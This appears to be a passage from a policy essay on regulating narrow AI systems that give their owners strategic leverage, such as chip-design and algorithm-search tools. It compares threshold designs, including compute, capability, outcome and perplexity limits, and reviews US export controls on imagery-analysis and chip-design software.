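Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a related control, a limit on the computing power each company uses to improve AI. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, but they treat anything that needs little computation as negligible. That simplification is sensible for slowing general AI, but it would leave AlphaChip almost entirely uncounted.

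### Limits on how far AI exceeds people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or provide for a penalty.

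OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity comes from a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki had argued for this measure eight days earlier, saying that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

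Perplexity cannot measure a narrow system's leverage. AlphaChip has no perplexity on text because it doesn't predict text. Evo 2 has a perplexity on DNA, but DNA has only four letters, so blind guessing already scores 4 and the figure can't be compared with a score for English. AlphaEvolve would have Gemini's score however many useful algorithms its search found. A general model fine-tuned for chip design might get worse at predicting ordinary text, in which case it would score as less intelligent while becoming more valuable to its owner.

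The measure also misses a lot of progress in general models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

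Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare between companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of leading closed models, which Ivanov doubts, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

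OpenAI could keep its principle and measure each field separately, but comparing AI with people still wouldn't show whether a system gives its owner leverage over rivals. Stockfish is far better at chess than any person, but so are many rival programs. OpenAI has a different aim, which is for people to be able to monitor and control AI. Its post says competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

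### How the six designs compare

The table uses the levels discussed above. A system "passes" if the design correctly excludes it, and is a "false alarm" if the design catches it even though it gives little leverage.

| Design | AlphaChip | AlphaEvolve | Evo 2 | Secret chip system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lines: 10²⁰ FLOP for chips, 10²³ for biology | False alarm | Passes | False alarm | Caught, if the owner reports it | Reports from many small developers |
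| Capability: 1.5 times the best tool on sale | Passes | Passes, if the comparison is with well-tuned code | Passes | Caught, if somebody tests it | Months of work for each test |
| Outcome: a six-month lead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught two years late at fourfold growth, missed at tenfold | Confidential figures from every rival |
| Risk: 1 in 10,000 | Probably passes | Probably passes | Unclear | Depends on the guesses | Expert panels |
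| Company: $1 billion a year on AI | False alarm | False alarm | Passes | Missed while the owner is small | Low, since few companies qualify |
| Limit on perplexity | No score | Gemini's score only | No comparable score | Missed | Low |

The capability threshold does best, but only if somebody knows that the system exists and tests it. The company threshold gives two false alarms, but it complements the capability threshold well because it is the only one that would make Google mention its narrow tools without first deciding whether they were powerful.

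### A combined design, from trigger to response

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another. They think compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A rule for strategic leverage can leave out compute and start with who owns the system.

Any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI would report annually on the AI tools, however small, that it uses in a few named fields, possibly chip design, algorithms for training AI, codebreaking and military sensing. A smaller organisation would report only if its own measurements showed that a tool in one of those fields beat the best one on sale by a factor of 1.5. This shouldn't be much of a burden, because a chip company has to compare its product with its competitors' anyway.

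The report would give the size of each gain and the evidence for it. For chips and algorithms, the regulator would multiply the gains and convert the result into months of lead, using a growth rate it set once a year. Multiplying matters because a company might have 15 individually unremarkable tools that together give it a six-month lead. Codebreaking and submarine tracking have no such formula, so experts would have to judge them case by case.

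A small panel of experts with security clearances would then have 30 days to decide whether to respond. The panel should be in a civilian agency such as CAISI, because a defence ministry might want the tool for itself. The company could keep working during the review, so it wouldn't lose any of its lead. The cutoffs are a matter of judgement, but the panel might record leads of under three months without acting on them, require good security and a report every six months for leads of three to twelve months, and consider stronger measures for longer leads.

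Google's published gains from AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve add up to a lead of about two weeks at fourfold growth, so the panel would simply file Google's report. The start-up with the secret system would have to report as soon as it measured the doubling in performance, well before its chips filled any data centre. At fourfold growth, the panel would put its potential lead at six months. If a second generation doubled performance again before anyone caught up, the lead would be 12 months at fourfold growth but 7.2 months at tenfold, so whether the company faced stronger measures could depend on the growth rate.

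### Responses that suit leverage

Many safeguards on general models stop users from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for making a pathogen. These safeguards offer little protection when the danger is that a system's owner will become too powerful, because the owner is then the user and is unlikely to train the system to refuse the owner's requests.

Security is the most familiar alternative. For automated research in strategic fields, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models roughly to RAND's security level 4, a demanding standard for resisting skilled state hackers. Their smaller size makes narrow systems easier to steal. A model with 100 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, so an employee could carry it out on a phone. A trillion-parameter model is 10,000 times as large, so a company can slow its theft by limiting how fast data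 leaves its servers. Security makes most sense when the likely thief is more dangerous than the owner, because otherwise it mainly prolongs the owner's lead.

Telling the government gives officials time to prepare, but it may also give them the advantage. American agencies already face a similar problem with software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a program's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. For a codebreaking discovery, the best response is usually to warn the people who can replace the code, as happened with HAWK, but an intelligence agency will sometimes argue for secrecy. A legislative committee should therefore see the report too.

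Shared access reduces the lead directly. If rivals can license a chip-design tool three months after its owner starts using it, they can't be much more than three months behind. AT&T set a precedent in 1956, when it settled an American antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge to almost any American company. Compulsory licensing would weaken the incentive to build such tools, so it is better kept for the longest leads, and the owner should be able to charge a fair price. Sharing the tool with companies abroad might also require export licences.

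Neither sharing nor securing a submarine tracker would work well. Sharing it would put more countries' submarines at risk, and securing it would leave its owner with the same power over everyone else. The useful measures are political, such as a promise not to follow missile submarines, but rivals would have trouble checking that anyone kept it.

### Finding systems that nobody sells

All of this depends on the regulator hearing about the system. Chips on sale are easy to find because specialist firms buy new ones and take them apart. A company can avoid this inspection by using its chips only in its own data centres. Firms also can't inspect a better training algorithm this way, because it isn't a physical product.

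Requiring companies to report internal use is the least burdensome remedy. California already requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, and a legislature could extend that requirement to narrow tools in the named fields. This would work for companies that intend to comply, or that expect a large enough fine if they don't. It wouldn't expose a tool that a company had decided to hide, and some companies might not notice that an internal program had become strategically important.

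Whistleblowers can expose deliberate concealment, but narrow projects have few people who know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden system has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, a report is almost certain. With ten, the chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. California's law protects employees who work for a frontier developer, manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, and report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A layout engineer at a chip start-up meets none of those conditions. Lawmakers could extend the protection to anyone who reports an undeclared tool in the named fields.

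Audits cost the most and could find the most, provided auditors can choose what they look at. Anthropic's policy calls for outside review of some of its Risk Reports. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. An auditor with access to logs like these could look for tools the company had never declared. At a chip company, the auditor could compare the number of tape-outs with the number of engineers and ask what explained any sudden improvement.

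Inspectors who look only for large computing clusters would miss the secret system. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and provides for searches for hidden groups through supply chains, electricity use and inspections. But a single H100, well under that limit, could do the 10²¹ FLOP of training in about 24 days at the speed in the European Commission's example. The draft's interviews with researchers would be more likely to uncover the system.

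Defence ministries are the hardest case, because the frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States largely exempt them. The annual report would cover a contractor's tool until the contractor delivered it. After that, only people with clearances would know how well it worked. An American official who was worried about such a tool could go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Those committees could also require the military to send them a yearly list of its narrow systems, in the same format that companies would use. Other countries would never see the list, so they would have to rely on spies or on signs that a system was in use, such as repeated detection of their submarines.

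## Controlling narrow tools through export licences

Governments already control some narrow software because of the advantage it could give another country. They list the software by what it does, not by how intelligent it is or how much computation went into it, and require a licence from anyone who wants to send it abroad. This method can cover a small program that every frontier AI law misses, but it protects the owner's lead instead of limiting it.

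### How a control-list entry works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Every entry has a code, such as 3D006, in which the 3 means electronics and the D means software. Each entry describes the item, gives the reasons for controlling it, and refers to a chart showing which destinations require a licence. Companies normally classify their own products. A product that fits no entry falls into a leftover category, EAR99, and its maker can send it to most customers without a licence.

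A safety threshold covers any system that reaches a set level, even one that nobody foresaw, while an export-control entry covers only tools that fit its description, however weak they are. California's law can impose duties on a developer for a model it uses only internally, but an exporter has none until it sends the tool abroad or, in some cases, shows it to a foreigner at home.

Many entries on export control lists start in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states, including Russia but not China, that agree on common lists by consensus. The United States also has a temporary class for items too new for those lists. The Commerce Department can add an item to this class, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item could give the United States an important military or intelligence advantage or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. These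 criteria are closer to a test for strategic leverage than anything in the frontier AI laws.

### Software that finds objects in satellite pictures

On January 6, 2020, the United States used the temporary class for a narrow AI tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software for training a neural network to recognise objects from above. To fit the entry, a program must do four things:

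1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the pictures.
2. It adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of the marked examples so that they vary less.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, on examples with and without the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other pictures.

An army looking for missile trucks would want much the same functions. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for US government agencies.

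The description is precise, which also makes it easy to avoid. It would not cover a program that did the same job through typed commands instead of a graphical interface, or one that used a network that wasn't convolutional. Nine months after the rule, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which recognises images without convolution and has since become a standard alternative.

An item stays in the temporary class for one year unless the bureau extends it, and the government must propose an international control in the meantime. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports the first extension, to January 2022. Wassenaar's members had not held their 2020 plenary, where they could have agreed on a permanent control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series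 Supplement* (2022) added another year. No further extension was available, because the maximum is three years according to Braverman and Wong's *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (2020).

The control appears to have lapsed on January 6, 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of temporary items, lists that as the date the software moves to EAR99. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still includes the entry with the same date and lists no amendment after January 2022. Unless the bureau moved the software to another entry, American companies have been free to sell it to most of the world for nearly four years.

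### Software for the most advanced transistors

The second control, which concerns gate-all-around transistors, has lasted longer because Wassenaar's members agreed on it first. A transistor is a switch that uses a gate to turn a current on and off. In this design the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, so less current leaks when the switch is off and engineers can make the transistor smaller. In *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the design key to chips at 3 nanometres and below, and expects military uses such as communication satellites.

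Entry 3D006 covers design software "specially designed" for chips with these transistors. The software must also be specially designed either to turn a description of a chip's logic into a layout the factory can use, or to optimise power or timing. The bureau published the rule in August 2022, and the entry took effect on October 14 with no expiry date.

It is hard to say which chip-design programs are "specially designed" for one type of transistor, because a program may handle several types and merely suit one of them best. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that the phrase could be hard to apply when a program's details are secret, and asked the industry which features made software especially suitable. It listed help with placement and routing as one possibility. AlphaChip does placement, but it arranges blocks without regard to the shape of the transistors inside them, so the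 phrase probably doesn't cover it.

The control also came late. Wassenaar's members agreed on it in December 2021, but it took effect in the United States ten months later, after Samsung had begun making gate-all-around chips in June 2022. The secret chip-design system in the earlier example would give its owner a lead of at most six months, so a control that took this long might start after the lead had ended.

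### The 2025 cut-off

The bureau can move much faster by writing to individual companies. In May 2025 it told the three main sellers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. Siemens's letter was dated May 23 (Ma and Zhong, 2025, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*), and Synopsys received one on May 29. Verdict describes the restrictions as a response to China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The restrictions stayed in place after talks in London in June, but the bureau withdrew them on July 2. *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that this was in exchange for a compromise on rare earths.

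MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) reports that the three companies together held more than 70% of the Chinese market. China supplied about a sixth of Synopsys's revenue, and the company suspended its financial forecasts when its letter arrived. On the day the restrictions ended, Synopsys was restoring its customers' access and assessing the effect on its business (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had resumed sales and support by July 3. That September, Synopsys's chief executive named the restrictions as one of several reasons for weak sales of ready-made circuit designs, because they had disrupted new chip projects in China.

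Chinese chip designers were probably at greater risk than the sellers. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, noted that the designers depend heavily on this software, and judged that a lasting ban would have been so disruptive that the ban looked more like a bargaining tactic. The ban's six weeks were too short to test how disruptive a lasting one would be, because customers usually buy the software for fixed terms and many could have kept using the copies they had.

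The episode suggests that chip-design software can give far more leverage than AlphaChip's ten days of lead. AlphaChip's leverage depends on how much better its layouts are than those of the next-best tool, whereas a ban's leverage depends on how much better the complete set of Western tools is than whatever Chinese companies could use instead. If the ban had lasted and the replacements had produced chips with half the performance per watt, then by the lead-time formula China's developers would have fallen six months further behind, assuming fourfold annual growth. An American company would have gained the same lead by inventing a tool that doubled performance per watt.

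This leverage comes mostly from decades of accumulated code and the sellers' close work with chip factories, which a clever new program can't easily reproduce. Little of it comes from AI. The leverage was also not decisive, because China had enough control over rare earths to bargain against it.

### Chinese substitutes

The sellers' market share suggests Chinese companies had been slow to replace foreign tools. Nearly three years after the 2022 control, foreign companies still had most of the Chinese market, and Tom's Hardware called their tools far more versatile than Chinese ones. But this is weak evidence about the effect of a full ban. The 2022 entry covered only software for the newest transistors, and Chinese companies could still buy nearly everything else, so they had limited reason to switch.

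Some Chinese companies were already developing their own design tools before the 2025 ban. Huawei announced in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, which are several generations behind chips with gate-all-around transistors. In October 2025 Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier, released software for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, which are much easier to design than advanced processors. Neither product shows that China can replace the whole set of tools. But the ban gave every Chinese chip company a reason to buy from local suppliers, who get money and bug reports from their customers.

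The evidence of substitution is stronger for the wider technology sector. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from American restrictions. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with steady domestic investment.

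The formula shows how quickly a substitute could use up the advantage. If Chinese tools reached 90% of the performance of Western ones, the remaining gap would be

12 × ln(1/0.9) / ln(4) ≈ 0.9 months

at fourfold growth, compared with six months when they reached only half. The substitutes don't have to be as good as the originals to make a ban nearly worthless.

### Model weights and the controls of 2026

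The United States also tried putting a compute threshold on its export list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, with most duties due to start on May 15. Besides restricting chips, the rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The secret chip-design system, trained with 10²¹ operations, would have fallen below that threshold by a factor of 100,000. Entry 3D006 might have covered the system if its makers had built it for gate-all-around chips.

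The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. The rule did not formally end until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the new rule deleted the entry for model weights.

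The November rule mainly restricts chips and access to them. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese company could train the secret system on a single rented H100, which is far below the limit.

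The rule exempts one narrow kind of AI by name, commercial recommender systems. Online shops and social media companies can run these systems above the limit because the bureau thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. China took the opposite view in 2020, when it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports during the American attempt to force a sale of TikTok. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China's commerce ministry is adding 40 items, from fields including AI, to a separate list of products that companies must register before export.

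Another part of the November rule could limit a foreign chip-design tool by restricting the manufacture of the chips it is used to design. A Chinese company with an excellent design tool, for example, would still need someone to make its chips. Factories abroad must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers from certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

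In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two general models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) calls this the first export control on specific AI models and reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. By November it had released a successor, Fable 5.2. The order shows that a government can restrict a model it already knows about within days, without using a threshold. It also shows that restricting foreigners' access can lead to everyone losing access.

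### How licences would treat narrow systems

| System | Does an entry describe it? | Effect on its owner |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Probably not | None; Google has published the code, and US controls generally exclude published software |
| AlphaEvolve | No | None from its search program |
| Evo 2 | No | None; anyone can download it |
| Secret chip-design system | Yes, if built for gate-all-around chips | None while it stays in the country |
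| Submarine tracker | Probably; the list already includes some sonar software | A contractor needs a licence to sell it abroad, but its own navy can use it freely |

Export licensing works best for the submarine tracker. Company policies don't mention sonar and the frontier AI laws exclude narrow models, but export officials have for years controlled software that processes sound from towed underwater microphones. They could do this because they knew the task and could describe it. They would have had much more trouble describing AlphaEvolve, which is useful because engineers can apply it to almost any problem whose solutions a program can score.

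An export licence doesn't restrict how the owner uses a tool. If an American contractor built a tracker that worked, export controls would keep it from China and leave the US Navy with the only one. An American official might want that, but it would trouble anyone worried about a nuclear power losing its deterrent, because the imbalance would last longer. Controls on a chip tool raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since they stop rivals from narrowing the lead by licensing the tool.

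The export-control descriptions could still be useful for a domestic reporting rule. Entry 3D006 already defines a class of chip-design software in legal language that companies have had to apply since 2022. A legislature could require large AI companies to report any tool that fits such a description, whether or not they plan to export it. It would have to drop the words "specially designed", or companies would argue about them as exporters do. It would also have to revise the wording every year or two to keep the rule from being tied to one kind of network, as the imagery rule is.
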